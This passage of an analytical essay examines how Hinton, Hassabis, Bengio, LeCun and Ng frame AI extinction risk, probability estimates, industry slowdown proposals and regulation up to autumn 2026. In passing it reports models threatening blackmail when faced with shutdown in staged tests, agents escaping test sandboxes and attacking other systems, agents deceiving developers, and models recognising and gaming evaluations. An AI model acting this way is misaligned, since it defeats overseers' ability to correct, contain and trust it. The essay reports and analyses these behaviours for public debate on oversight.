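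| December 2025 | CNN, in Tapper's words | AI "takes over the world" | 10 to 20% | None |
| June 2026 | Profile in Fortune | Human extinction | 10 to 20% | 30 years |

The percentages barely change, but they cannot all describe the same belief. If half of all AI takeovers ended in extinction, a 10 to 20 per cent chance of a takeover would mean a 5 to 10 per cent chance of extinction. The period also matters, because a 20 per cent risk over 20 years would rise to about 28 per cent over 30 years at the same yearly rate, well above the figure reported from the BBC.

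An undated Fortune article gives another version of the estimate, a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humans *after* superintelligence is developed. This probability is conditional on superintelligence, so the overall chance of extinction by that route would be lower unless superintelligence was certain to arrive.

Some of this variation may come from Hinton and some from the people summarising him. On CNN, Tapper stated the figure and asked whether this was "a very real fear". Hinton agreed that it was, without repeating or correcting the number.

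### The estimate he doesn't usually give

At the METR session, Hinton explained that 10 to 20 per cent was not his own view. "I actually think that the risk is more than 50%," he said, adding that he had not given that figure because other people thought the risk was lower. The lower figure "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know". People who quote it as Hinton's estimate are therefore quoting his impression of what a group of experts believes, and the range is not a margin of error around his own figure.

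Hinton didn't say how he had combined the opinions, but a simple average can give a similar result. The estimates of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award average about 23 per cent if Hinton's is counted as 50 per cent. Bengio told Australia's ABC in July 2023 that his estimate for a catastrophic outcome was about 20 per cent. LeCun's was below 0.01 per cent, in keeping with his comparison to an asteroid.

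(50 + 20 + 0.01) ÷ 3 = 23 per cent

Without Hinton's estimate, the other two average 10 per cent. Adding Max Tegmark's 2025 estimate of at least 90 per cent to the original three raises the average to at least 40 per cent. If the fourth person is instead a sceptic who puts the risk at zero, the average falls to 17.5 per cent, which is within Hinton's range. The average therefore depends heavily on whom Hinton counts as "everybody I know", since the choice of a fourth person can more than double it.

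The method of averaging matters just as much. A simple average hardly registers the difference between one chance in 10,000 and one in a billion, although that is an enormous disagreement. Some forecasters prefer to average the odds by multiplying them. The odds for the three prize-winners are 1 to 1, 1 to 4 and 1 to 9,999. Multiplying 1 by 4 by 9,999 and taking the cube root gives about 34, and odds of 1 to 34 mean a chance of roughly 3 per cent. The same three opinions can produce 23 per cent or 3 per cent. (AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers had a similar gap, with a mean of about 14 per cent and a median of 5.)

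Hinton has some reason to defer to his colleagues, because if equally well-informed people look at the same arguments and worry less, that is some evidence that he worries too much. Yet this deference seems at odds with his advice to young researchers in Stockholm, which was to keep an idea until they had worked out why it was wrong and to "just ignore what other people say". He traced this attitude partly to a childhood as an atheist at a Christian school, and partly to hearing a radio programme about continental drift, which nearly all geologists had dismissed. The advice suits research, because a field benefits when a few stubborn people pursue unpopular ideas, and most of the failures waste only the researchers' own time. A public estimate of the risk of extinction may influence governments, so there is more reason to allow for being wrong.

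Averaging experts' public estimates can count the same doubts twice. Suppose someone averages the three prize-winners' estimates but knows only Hinton's public figure, and so uses 15 per cent for him instead of 50. The average drops from 23 per cent to about 12. His colleagues' doubts have lowered it twice, once through Hinton's own adjustment and again in the new calculation. If many experts adjust their public figures towards one another, they will also seem to agree more than they do.

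### Should experts give a number at all?

The main objection to the estimate is that there are no past cases to test it against. A weather forecaster who gives a 10 per cent chance of rain on 100 different days can check whether it rained on about ten of them, but no civilisation is known to have built superintelligence. If humanity is still here in 2054, that will not show whether a forecast of 20 per cent was right or wrong, because the forecast allowed an 80 per cent chance of survival.

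Hinton made a joke in Stockholm that shows how unreliable a calculation can be when its inputs are guesses. He put the chance of a psychologist winning the physics prize at one in two million, and the chance of it happening if he was dreaming at one in two, which made it a million times more likely that he was dreaming. The division is correct, but he had made up both numbers and left out how rarely he dreams about winning the prize.

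Speakers and listeners can also understand a percentage differently. In September 2026, a resignation post by an Anthropic researcher brought such estimates to millions of people who hadn't seen them before. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explained that 10 per cent can be shorthand inside an AI laboratory for "enormous uncertainty", while the public hears a safety alarm. It compared the estimate to an aircraft maker expecting a one in ten chance of catastrophe from its next generation of planes. The comparison fairly conveys how the number sounds, but Hinton has no tests or crash records on which to base his estimate.

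Still, Hinton's refusal to give a number in 2023 did not prevent misunderstanding, and one outlet reported his answer as a "small chance". Answers without numbers can also make disagreements look smaller or larger than they are. The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, quoted Hinton's figure and asked five experts whether AI posed an existential risk. Three said no. Someone who thought the chance was 2 per cent could honestly have answered either way, so the split doesn't show how far apart the five were. The gap between Hinton and LeCun is clear because both gave numbers, and Hinton's 10 per cent is at least a thousand times LeCun's 0.01 per cent.

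A rough number is therefore more useful than a vague phrase, provided that the speaker specifies the outcome, the period and how much of the number is guesswork. On CBS, Hinton said how much of his was guesswork. He could also give both of his figures, as he did to METR, because an audience learns more about the state of expert opinion from the gap between "more than 50" and "10 to 20" per cent than from either figure alone.

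Another advantage of numbers is that people can revise them when the evidence changes. In December 2025 Hinton told Tapper that he was "probably more worried" than he had been in 2023, because AI had become better at reasoning and at deceiving people. But Tapper read him the figure Hinton had given METR 18 months earlier and did not ask whether it had gone up.

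## Hassabis as a builder who also warns

Demis Hassabis won a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry the day after Hinton won the physics prize. Both men had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Hinton had left Google a few weeks before it came out, while Hassabis stayed to run the company's AI laboratory. He was still chief executive of Google DeepMind in July 2026. By September he was its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

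### A prize for predicting proteins

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does in the body. Working out a single shape in a laboratory could take years. AlphaFold predicts it from the order of the amino acids, partly by comparing versions of the same protein in different species. If the 80th amino acid is usually small in species where the 10th is unusually large, the two probably touch in the folded protein, because a larger one leaves less room for the other. Many clues like this narrow down the shapes the chain could take. AlphaFold predicted 200 million shapes in a year, according to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*.

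Hassabis talked about scientific rigour and "going after the big questions" in a telephone call (Nobel Prize website, *Demis Hassabis*). On 7 December, he told reporters in Stockholm that every function in biology depends on proteins (Associated Press, *Demis Hassabis explains what can be expected next with his groundbreaking discoveries*, 2024).

AlphaFold gives Hassabis a good reason to expect great benefits from AI, but it is not AGI. It makes one kind of prediction and has no goals of its own, so it is more like the systems Bengio wants to build than the agents Bengio fears. A general system might also decide which diseases to study and plan the experiments, but AlphaFold's success doesn't show that medicine needs one.

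### What he told television audiences

Hassabis described himself as cautiously optimistic in *CEO of Google DeepMind* (2024), a 17-minute PBS interview with Walter Isaacson. His best-known broadcast followed in April 2025, when Scott Pelley interviewed him for *60 Minutes*, 18 months after the programme's report on Hinton. Hassabis said AI might bring the end of disease within reach in the next decade and lead to "radical abundance", an end to scarcity. He said designing one drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI might cut the time to months or even weeks.

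That last promise probably applies to only part of drug development. Much of the time is spent testing drugs in people, and a computer can't quickly establish whether a drug causes harm after a year of use. Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind, in a "second workday" that starts at about 10 p.m. In April 2026 the company still expected to begin human trials of cancer treatments later that year, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026).

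Hassabis warned on *60 Minutes* that people could use AI to do harm and that its makers could lose control of it as it became more powerful and autonomous. He raised the same two dangers with CNN's Anna Stewart at a London festival in June 2025. The week before, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, but Eadicicco and Stewart reported in *Google's DeepMind CEO has two worries when it comes to AI* that Hassabis was less concerned about employment. He wanted to know how to restrict access to powerful systems so that "a bad actor" could not repurpose them. Restricting access would help with misuse but not with makers losing control of their own systems.

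To address the risk of losing control of AI, Hassabis told Pelley that developers should give it a value system and guardrails, "much in the way that you would teach a child". Hinton has also compared training an AI to raising a child, but to make the opposite point, that programmers don't decide what it learns. Hassabis partly agrees, as he told Pelley that new abilities can emerge in training without anyone programming them, and unwanted goals might emerge in the same way.

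His forecasts for AGI have become more urgent. In May 2023, the day after news broke that Hinton had left Google, he said it could be "just a few years" away, according to Bove's *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'* (2023). On *60 Minutes* he said 5 to 10 years, which meant 2030 to 2035. At Davos in January 2026 he gave a 50 per cent chance of AI with human-level cognitive abilities by the end of the decade, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026). He was more cautious than Amodei, who said on the same panel that AI might match Nobel laureates in many fields by 2026 or 2027. Hassabis agreed that coding and mathematics were advancing quickly but expected the natural sciences to be harder. Four months later he said that AGI could arrive in four years or sooner, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026).

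His language changed even more than his dates. In January 2026 Hassabis told Bloomberg that Elon Musk's talk of the singularity was "very premature", according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI starts improving so fast that nobody can foresee the result. By May he was telling audiences that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity". The two remarks don't strictly conflict, since the second still places the singularity in the future, but only the second sounds like a warning. At Stanford that month he spoke of a "species-level transition" that left "little margin for error", according to The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at "species-level transition"* (2026). He also said that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times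 faster, which would mean within a decade if the Industrial Revolution took a century.

Hassabis has given odds for when AGI will arrive but not for whether it will end in disaster. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in July 2025, he declined to give a number because it would suggest a precision that nobody has. He said only that the risk was above zero and probably not negligible.

### The case for careful builders

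Hassabis's interviews add up to an argument for continuing to build AI while warning about it. AI could cure diseases and end scarcity, so giving it up would be a great loss. Companies and countries are competing to build it, so its development would continue even if one laboratory stopped. It is therefore better for people who take the dangers seriously to be among the leaders, where they can set an example and influence the rules. Governments should then agree on international standards that everyone has to follow.

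Hassabis's caution predates the public debate. A few weeks before ChatGPT's release, he told TIME's Billy Perrigo that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things". In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025), Perrigo recalled that Hassabis had compared some people in the field to experimentalists who don't realise they are holding dangerous material.

Every laboratory can use his argument, which weakens it. OpenAI's founders started their company in 2015 partly because they did not want Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before, to develop AGI alone. In 2021, people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic because they wanted a more safety-minded laboratory. Both groups had a reason to think they would be more careful than the others, and both added a competitor to the race.

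Adding a careful laboratory may not reduce the danger. Suppose five laboratories each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 per cent. Adding a sixth with a 1 per cent chance raises the total to about 10.5 per cent. The newcomer reduces the danger only if it replaces a less careful rival or persuades others to improve. If all five original laboratories became as careful as the newcomer, their combined risk would fall to 4.9 per cent.

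DeepMind's history supports the objection. In April 2026 Hassabis said the laboratory had sped up over the previous two to three years, after merging with Google Brain, another Google research group, and working more like a start-up. He had signed the extinction statement near the start of that period.

Hassabis acknowledges that the race is dangerous. He told *60 Minutes* that one of his "big worries" was that it could become "a race to the bottom for safety", VentureBeat (2025) reported. At Stanford he called it "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), and asked for regulation "fleet-footed" enough to keep up. He argues that competition makes it hard for any one company to slow down, so the rules have to cover all of them. In January 2026 he had told Semafor that shortages of components such as high-bandwidth memory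 were already holding AI back. Albergotti (2026) suggested in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* that the shortages might act as natural guardrails. Like the rules Hassabis wants, a shortage can slow several companies at once without requiring them to trust one another.

He set out a plan for such rules on 14 July 2026, in a manifesto and in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The United States would create a standards body to test the most advanced models. Companies would share each model with the body up to 30 days before release, and the body could coordinate a slowdown if it found serious risks. The Decoder reported that participation would be voluntary at first and mandatory later, and that other countries were expected to follow. The industry would pay for the body, which Hassabis modelled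 on FINRA, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision.

This would address the race better than good intentions would, but a review tied to release could miss models that a company uses only internally. Those may be among the most dangerous if they help build their successors. As long as participation is voluntary, a company that shares its models for review still competes with those that don't.

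More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies described the same difficulty that month in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development, which suggests they did not expect careful companies to control it alone.

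Another problem with relying on careful builders to lead is that they may fall behind. Fortune (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 3 outperformed its rivals in late 2025, but that by August 2026 Google's models were no longer competitive with the best in America. If a laboratory gets its influence from leading, DeepMind was losing influence. It could catch up by working faster, but that would mean giving up the caution that was supposed to justify its lead.

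### Hassabis and Hinton on the same questions

Hassabis has said that nobody in the world knows what happens next, much as Hinton told CBS "we just don't know". Hinton still puts the risk at "10 to 20 per cent", which he calls a wild guess, while Hassabis refuses to give a number. Hassabis avoids false precision, but an audience learns even less about the size of the risk from his phrase "cautious optimism" than from Hinton's estimate.

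Hinton and Hassabis hold closer views on slowing down than their careers suggest. In May 2023 Hinton thought a pause was unrealistic, but he later signed the call to ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Hassabis wants a slowdown to be available if testing reveals serious dangers. The ban would require developers to win scientists' agreement before building superintelligence, whereas Hassabis's plan would let them go ahead until tests found a problem. That difference matters a great deal if models can recognise when they are being tested, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says they increasingly can.

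Hinton and Hassabis differ most over who should decide. Hinton wants governments to force large companies to spend more on safety, while Hassabis gives the central role to a standards body that the companies would pay for. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei also published plans with independent testing and a US-led body, though they and Hassabis disagreed about Washington's role. Industry funding could help such a body hire people who understand the models, but it might also make it reluctant to stop a profitable release. In *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (Axios, 2025), Hassabis said that when companies deploy a technology, "the people that are being affected" should have a say. An industry-funded body would not automatically give those people a say.

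### The slowdown call of September 2026

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay of about 3,800 words calling for slower AI development. He warned that rogue agents might take over the entire internet, perhaps within six months. A few days earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

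*Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) lists three steps that Amodei proposed. First, AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to bring authoritarian countries into the arrangement. The first step could fill the gap in Hassabis's July plan, because evaluators inside a company might see models that it never releases.

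Musk and Altman endorsed the essay within hours. Hassabis followed at 7 p.m. Eastern time, writing on X that it "points towards the right path forward" and that "the details need working through".

His post made no specific commitments for Google DeepMind, such as admitting evaluators, delaying a model or limiting how fast the company improved its systems. Altman had at least told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Berkowitz wrote that it remained to be seen whether the companies agreed on what "slow" meant and would follow through.

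Amodei had also written that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies led China's, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. If the lead were six months, a nine-month slowdown would put American companies three months behind. Hassabis could therefore support the essay's direction without accepting a long delay.

A slowdown might also suit Google by giving it time to catch up, which is a reason to ask about Hassabis's motives. But commercial interest can't explain all of his position. He was urging caution in 2022, and he proposed a possible slowdown two months before Amodei's essay.

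### Questions about money

Interviewers have often asked Hassabis about business, but mostly about strategy. CNBC's interview in January 2026 covered Google's position against its competitors and the advantage of its financial strength, according to Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026). At Davos that month, he described DeepMind as the "engine room of Google" and said it was getting used to shipping models "more and more quickly". According to the transcript posted by Versolexis, the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, then asked Amodei whether independent AI companies could last until enough revenue arrived, rather than asking Hassabis how his comments fitted with his warnings about a race.

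Pelley treated Hassabis admiringly. He introduced him in 2025 as "a genius who may hold the cards of our future", according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Artificial intelligence could end disease, lead to "radical abundance"*. The report raised the worry that companies competing for dominance might neglect safety, but CBS News' written account doesn't mention Google's profits from AI or whether the company would hold back a product. Pelley had been more direct in 2023, when he asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whether society was prepared for what was coming, as CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* records.

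Hassabis's team invited Roberto Nickson to interview him in Mountain View. The interview, *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything* (2026), covers AlphaFold, cures for disease and when AGI might arrive. In another interview that year, with Fortune, Hassabis argued that commercial success was vital because it let Google offer AlphaFold and similar tools to the public for free. This is a good point about AlphaFold, but it doesn't address what Google would do if a profitable model looked dangerous.

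Other people in the debate have faced more suspicion than Hassabis. Jake Tapper asked Hinton whether he should have supported Google's whistleblowers more, and reporters linked LeCun's optimism to Meta's interests. When Altman and Amodei called for a slower pace, the former White House official David Sacks dared their companies to slow down voluntarily and said that otherwise the call was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. In July, Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis emerges as unifying voice for the AI industry* (2026) had contrasted Hassabis with leaders "carrying baggage", including Altman and Amodei.

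His reputation for caution may explain the gentler treatment, but unlike Hinton, he still had a large company's interests to consider. Interviewers could easily test him on his July plan by asking whether Google will submit its next model for outside review 30 days before release, even if its rivals refuse.

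## Hinton's broadcasts of 2025 and 2026

In an interview with Brook Silva-Braga that CBS broadcast in April 2025, Hinton compared AI to a "really cute tiger cub". He said people were like its owner, who ought to worry unless they could be very sure that it would not want to kill them when it grew up. The same month, Hassabis promised *60 Minutes* viewers "radical abundance".

Hinton offered the tiger cub comparison as the best way to understand the problem "emotionally", according to CBS News. It is weaker as an argument because it assumes what LeCun disputes. People know what a cub turns into because they have seen adult tigers, but nobody has seen a superintelligent AI. LeCun could add that tigers kill because evolution made them hunters. The comparison between the cub's owner and us is closer, since a cub's friendliness today is a poor guide to what it will want later. Nine months later,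 Bengio used the same animal on *Radio Davos* to explain why nobody can check an AI's goals.

Hinton was also harsher about the AI companies than he had been on leaving Google, when he said it had "acted very responsibly". Now he was disappointed that Google had reversed its position on military uses of AI, and he accused the big companies of lobbying for less regulation when there was hardly any. He wanted them to devote "like a third" of their computing power to safety research. CBS asked the companies he had mentioned for their figures, and none gave one. That doesn't prove the share was small, but a company near a third would have had good reason to tell CBS. Nobody had checked this way in 2023, when Hinton told PBS that 99 per cent of the money went into developing AI.

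### Why Hinton gave up on control

In August 2025 Hinton told a conference that AI would need something like a mother's instinct to protect her baby. Rogelberg reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (2025) that Hinton wanted people to act as the baby instead of trying to dominate the AI. Anderson Cooper interviewed him about the idea on CNN that week.

CNN's *Anderson Cooper 360 Degrees* (2025) first played a clip from the conference in which Hinton said that people in the field kept insisting that humans had to stay dominant and AI submissive. "That's not going to work," he said. His reasoning starts from two subgoals he had long warned about, survival and control, and Fortune reported that he expects a superintelligent AI to want both. People would then be trying to restrain an AI that wanted to get free and could find ways around a lock or an off switch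 that its designers had not anticipated. Better restrictions might hold for a while, but each more capable system would test them again. Hinton concludes that people have to change what the AI wants, since they are unlikely to stop it becoming more capable.

Hinton told Cooper that a mother and her baby were "pretty much the only example" of a less smart being controlling a smarter one. In an interview with Zhao (2025), he explained that a great deal of evolution had gone into this, and that a mother cannot bear the sound of her baby crying. Mothers who could ignore the crying would have had fewer surviving children, so their indifference would have become rare over many generations. He admitted to Zhao that he had held this view for only a few months.

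A baby's control over its mother is limited, though. It can get her out of bed at night, but she decides where it lives and what it may do. Babies also grow up and take over these decisions, whereas in Hinton's version people never would. If the plan worked, people would be safe and perhaps happy, but they might never again decide their own future. Under Bostrom's broad definition of existential risk, that could count as a catastrophe. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who spoke at the same conference, raised a related objection. She told CNN that she thought Hinton had framed the problem wrongly and that she wanted AI that preserved people's dignity and their ability to act for themselves.

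### What is missing from the plan

Cooper asked whether anyone could build such an instinct. "We don't know how to do that yet," Hinton said, but he added that evolution had managed it and people should be able to as well. Entrepreneur reported that he made the same admission at the conference and called a caring AI "the only good outcome".

The admission leaves out most of what engineers would need. Evolution produced maternal care through countless failures, each of which killed some offspring, and it favoured care because babies carry their mothers' genes. An AI has no such link to people. Developers could reward a model for caring answers instead, but that brings back Bengio's problem of goals that nobody can check. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he has stopped taking his heart medicine and feels wonderful. A caring reply would annoy him, so he would give a cheerful one a better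 rating. A model trained on ratings like his could learn to sound like a good mother without having a good mother's goals.

It also isn't clear why a superintelligent AI would keep the maternal instinct if it could rewrite itself. Hinton told the conference that most caring AIs would not want to remove it, because they would not want people to die. This is reasonable, since few mothers would take a pill that made them stop loving their children. But an AI would protect a slightly wrong instinct just as firmly as the right one, so developers would have to get it right before the system became too powerful to correct. Some human mothers also neglect or harm their children, and a single such failure in a superintelligent system could affect everybody.

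LeCun's response was friendlier than usual. He wrote that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of LeCun's own plan for AI with built-in goals and guardrails, which would include empathy and submission to humans. Hinton had told the conference that submission would not work. Both men want to build the right drives into AI, but LeCun expects people to remain in charge of it.

Cooper also asked whether an American AI with maternal instincts would be at a disadvantage against a Chinese one without them. Hinton repeated his 2023 argument that countries would collaborate to prevent an AI takeover. At a conference in Shanghai a few weeks earlier, he had given a more practical reason: the methods for making an AI kind might be largely separate from those for making it clever. If so, a country could share its safety methods without giving away its lead. Sharing would work less well if kindness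 made a system slower or more expensive to run, which was the disadvantage Cooper had in mind.

The proposal did not come up in the aired version of Hinton's next major CNN interview, with Jake Tapper on 28 December. CNN opened the programme with a clip of him saying that people would be "toast" if they couldn't find a solution, but the interview itself included neither that sentence nor the solution he had in mind. He said that the least governments could do was require companies to test their chatbots properly before release, for example to make sure they did not encourage children to kill themselves. He called Trump's attempt to prevent any regulation "crazy".

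Tapper also asked what 2026 would bring. Hinton said that AI could now complete coding projects about an hour long, and that the length of the tasks it could do was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would reach eight-hour projects after three doublings, or 21 months, in September 2027. AI agents were often finishing software tasks of a day or more by late 2026, so his estimate was too cautious.

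### The statement of October 2025

Between the two CNN interviews, Hinton and Bengio signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on developing superintelligence. The Daily Beast's *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* reported more than 2,000 signatories, including Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and Stephen Fry, who discussed AI with Bengio on the BBC that autumn.

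The ban would end once there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The public could therefore keep the ban in place even if every scientist were satisfied. Stuart Russell, who also supported the statement, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense", just a proposal to require adequate safety measures. He has a point, because the prohibition could end, but the statement doesn't specify who would judge whether a consensus existed. Winners of the same Turing Award put the risk anywhere from below 0.01 per cent to more than 50 per cent, so a consensus might never come, and the ban would then be permanent in practice.

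In his comment on the statement, Bengio wrote that the most advanced AI could surpass most people at most mental tasks "within just a few years". For Hinton, a ban would also give researchers time to find out how to give AI the maternal instinct he had proposed.

### A year for Congress

By September 2026, AI agents had broken out of supposedly closed test environments and attacked other organisations' computers, so interviewers could ask about real events. In 2023, Tapper asked Hinton how AI could kill people, and Hinton could only describe what it might learn to do. When Australia's ABC Radio asked him a similar question three years later, he mentioned engineered viruses, mass manipulation and attacks on banks, power and water. But according to Wood (2026), in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*, he said that listing the methods missed the point, which was to make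 sure that a superintelligent system never wanted to use them.

He also told ABC that "we've seen them threatening to blackmail people if they're turned off". The models did this in tests with invented people, though the remark as Wood quotes it doesn't make that clear. Listeners to a radio interview can easily confuse staged tests with real incidents. A staged test can show that a model is capable of making a threat, while the real incidents show what agents did when nobody had set out to provoke them.

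Hinton said Amodei's essay on slowing down, published that weekend, was sensible. He said it would be foolish to build systems smarter than people before anyone knew how to control them. He said the honest range for the odds was well above 1 per cent and well below 99, which is almost exactly how he had begun his answer to CBS in April 2025.

The US Senate was arguing about a simpler remedy that week. John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, wanted a law that would let the government shut down dangerous AI systems made by companies such as Google and OpenAI. He asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the vote but fails if any senator objects. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected. He said Congress needed more facts and asked whether every search engine would need an off switch. Hinton told CNN that a "kill switch" would not hold up in the long run, according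 to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). This follows from his view that control by force will fail, though a switch that fails in the long run could still be useful against the agents of 2026, which are far from superintelligent.

On 16 September, the day after that dispute, Hinton spoke to senators at a private briefing that Bernie Sanders had convened for members of both parties. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the other speakers as Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Sanders had appeared after Hinton on Tapper's programme the previous December and said that the fear of AI running the world was "not quite so outrageous" as people had thought.

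According to Ma, Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. In a podcast interview on 6 October he spoke of one or two years. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business site, stressed in its summary of the 55-minute conversation that he meant the time left to prepare and was not predicting that AI would destroy humanity by then. He was concerned that AI might soon do much of the work of building its successors, which would leave governments less time to respond to each new system.

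On the day of the briefing, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Congress had essentially no chance of acting before the November elections. Hinton told the podcast's host, Nayeema Raza, that the meeting had made him slightly more optimistic, but that the senators who came were already worried about AI.

A week later, Sanders introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett (2026) in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The bill goes well beyond the statement Hinton had signed, which called for a ban that could in theory end. Hinton himself was recommending something closer to how governments regulate medicines.

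### Approval before release

Hinton told Raza that AI developers should have to supply evidence that a model is safe before releasing it, and that somebody independent should judge that evidence. AI companies mostly release a model after their own tests and fix problems as they appear. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States, by contrast, must first convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and that it works. The company usually tests the drug on animals, then on a few dozen volunteers, then on hundreds or thousands of patients, and the agency's own experts review the results.

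He told The Atlantic that the comparison with the FDA had resonated with senators at the briefing. Bengio had already compared AI companies to makers of aircraft and medicines on the BBC in 2023. The FDA comparison was much more specific than what Hinton had offered that year, when he told Tapper that he was no expert on regulation. Hassabis's July plan also included outside testing, but companies would take part voluntarily at first, whereas a regulator modeled on the FDA could refuse to approve a product.

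The comparison has weaknesses. A pill has the same chemistry inside and outside a trial, but an AI that recognises a test may behave better during it. Hinton told Raza that training by reward can teach a model how to pass its evaluation, so a regulator would need to tell whether its good behaviour was genuine. He also said that a model stored in a file does nothing, and that the danger starts when the company runs it to test it. A dangerous system might therefore escape before the company had applied for approval, so rules for the laboratory would have to cover that period.

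Speed is another difficulty. Hassabis put the average time to develop a drug at ten years, whereas AI companies release new models every few months. A regulator that took even a year to review each model would be approving systems that were already out of date. It could review only the most capable models, or only significant changes, but it would have to decide which changes were significant.

History also suggests that Congress may wait for a disaster. In 1938, the year after a liquid antibiotic containing a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people, Congress first required companies to show that medicines were safe before selling them.

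Hinton says he doesn't want to stop AI. He told The Atlantic that regulation should be like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes, and should still let people get rich by developing things. The comparison is a useful reply to people who think every rule is a ban, but approval before release is partly a brake, because a regulator must be able to refuse it. In the same interview, he said that the companies' promises to slow down were better than nothing but not good enough, and that the government needed independent evaluators. According to Huxiu, Hinton gave Amodei an A for his plan and an A+ for the courage to propose it.

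### Andrew Ng's case against the warnings

Unlike *60 Minutes* three years earlier, CBS's *Sunday Morning* report of 27 September included an expert who disagreed. For the report, described in CBS News' *AI risks* (2026), David Pogue interviewed Hinton, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, who has studied why AI systems might seek power. He then asked Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI programme, whether people should take the recent warnings seriously.

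Andrew Ng has argued for more than a decade that people shouldn't worry about AI causing human extinction. In 2015 he compared worrying about evil killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone had landed there. He meant that people cannot do useful work on a problem so far away, and that fear of it distracts from real ones, such as job losses. In 2023 he wrote in his newsletter, The Batch, that he had asked people who feared extinction how it would happen and found their answers vague. He said he could not prove that AI would never kill everyone, but he also could not prove that radio signals from Earth would never lead hostile aliens here.

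He also disputes the claim that people cannot control something more powerful than themselves. Corporations and governments are far more powerful than any individual, and societies have much experience steering them. Like LeCun, he points to how engineers made aircraft safe, and he expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to make it safe too. He thinks some large companies have encouraged the fear of extinction because strict licensing would hurt competitors who give their models away.

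Late in 2023, Ng gave GPT-4 access to a pretend command for starting a nuclear war and asked it to reduce carbon emissions, pointing out that people were their main cause. GPT-4 never used the command and instead suggested measures such as a publicity campaign. This is good evidence against the crude version of Hinton's example about carbon dioxide, and Hinton has since conceded that a really smart AI would understand what people meant.

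The experiment is weaker evidence about the agents of 2026. GPT-4 only had to refuse one obviously terrible option, whereas an agent working for days can choose among thousands of smaller steps, most of them harmless. People can also now answer part of Ng's complaint about vagueness by pointing to recent incidents in which agents deceived their developers. Those incidents don't show that such behaviour would lead to extinction, and Ng can still fairly ask how it would. His comparison with corporations also has a limit. A corporation consists of people who need sleep, can change their minds and may go to prison, and courts rely on all of this to control it.

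Ng's belief in gradual progress matters most for Pogue's main subject, which was AI that makes itself smarter. Hinton and Bengio published a paper on this the day after the broadcast, together with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others. Huxiu gives its title as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The idea is that AI helps to build a better AI, which then builds the next one faster. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before:

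12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months

The total never exceeds two years, however many generations follow. If each generation is only 10 per cent faster than the last, the limit is ten years. If a step such as training the model always takes at least three months, there can be no more than four generations a year. The paper describes the evidence as preliminary and lists computing power, data and training time as possible bottlenecks. Ng's optimism is more convincing if those bottlenecks persist.

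### Containment and an AI "Chernobyl"

On 13 October Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in signing an open letter with a narrower aim. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin 2026) reports that the signatories want a global organisation to write rules for containing any model capable of hacking and to keep a record of failures. Containment means keeping the model inside a sandbox while its developers test it. The proposal would cover some of the period before release that FDA-style approval could miss.

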